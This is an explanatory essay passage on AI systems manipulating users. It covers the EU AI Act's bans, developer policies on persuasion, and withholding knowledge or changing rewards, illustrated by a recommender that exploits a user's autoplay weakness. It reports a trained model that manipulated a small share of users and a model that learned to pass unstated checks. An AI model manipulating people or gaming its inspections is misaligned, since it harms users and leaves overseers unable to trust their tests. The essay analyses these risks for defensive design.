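The European Union's AI Act restricts what AI systems may do to people, whatever the systems know. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited two practices that are relevant here:

- **Manipulation.** A system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
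- **Exploiting vulnerability.** A system may not exploit vulnerabilities that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation.

In both cases the practice must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. National authorities enforce the rules, and fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

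Ana's app would probably fall outside both prohibitions. Her weakness has nothing to do with her age, a disability or her circumstances, and a court might not regard lost sleep as significant harm. It might also be hard to show that a technique was "purposefully" manipulative if the app found it by trial and error. The law is better suited to serious cases, such as a chatbot that persuades people with dementia to hand over their savings.

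The law can prohibit a practice because of its effect, so a company can't defend itself simply by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. This gives companies a reason to study how their systems affect people. They can hardly do that without learning about people's weaknesses, so the law may lead careful companies to gather more of this knowledge.

Developers' rules on persuasion and manipulation differ. OpenAI used to test its models for dangerous powers of persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework and left the subject to its Model Spec and its rules for users. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its own framework tracks in September 2025.

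A test of persuasive ability measures what a model can do when asked to persuade, so it doesn't show whether the model manipulates people unprompted. To find that out, testers have to look at ordinary conversations with many kinds of user. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well towards 98% of its users, so a small sample of conversations could easily have missed the other 2%.

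### Which approach suits which AI?

Withholding knowledge has the clear advantage of not depending on the AI having the right goal. A written rule or a modified score can contain errors, and someone with a copy of the model can train it to ignore the rule. A system that lacks a piece of knowledge can't use it, whatever its goal, until it relearns it.

Withholding knowledge is often practical for a constrained AI with a narrow task. A film recommender doesn't need to be trained on novels. Its makers can leave out the record of which episodes started automatically, or remove its ability to start them. It can still suggest a good film without understanding why Ana stays up. But if they still reward it for minutes watched, it will look for other ways to keep her watching. Changing the reward protects her more, and withholding the data limits the damage if the new reward is also wrong.

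If the company builds its recommender on a language model, the recommender will come with general information about human error. The company can still withhold what it knows about individuals. If the recommender has information that some people can't resist autoplay, but not that Ana is one of them, it can't target her until it has observed how she reacts.

A company may not want to do any of this, since exploiting Ana may be profitable. Both approaches depend on the company wanting to protect its users. If it doesn't, outside rules matter more than either approach.

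An aligned AI in development needs some account of people's mistakes to learn what they want, so it can't remain ignorant of them. Its makers can still control when it gets the details. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could remove dangerous biology from a model, keep it in a separate database and open the database only to users it trusts. Developers could also keep detailed records of individual people outside the model and give it more access as it passes more tests. The model would have its general concepts from the start, which Carlsmith's argument supports, but not detailed records of everyone it might try to influence. Filtering is weak against an attacker because a model can use whatever text it receives, but that ability would be useful here.

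Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about inspections is a reason to also withhold how people will check the AI's work. Developers can keep their test questions and their evaluators' habits out of the training data. They also have to keep the results of the checks out of the reward, since the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass simple checks that no one had described to it. Even with these precautions, retraining an AI because it failed an inspection selects for a version that passes that inspection, so developers will need new inspectors or tests next time.
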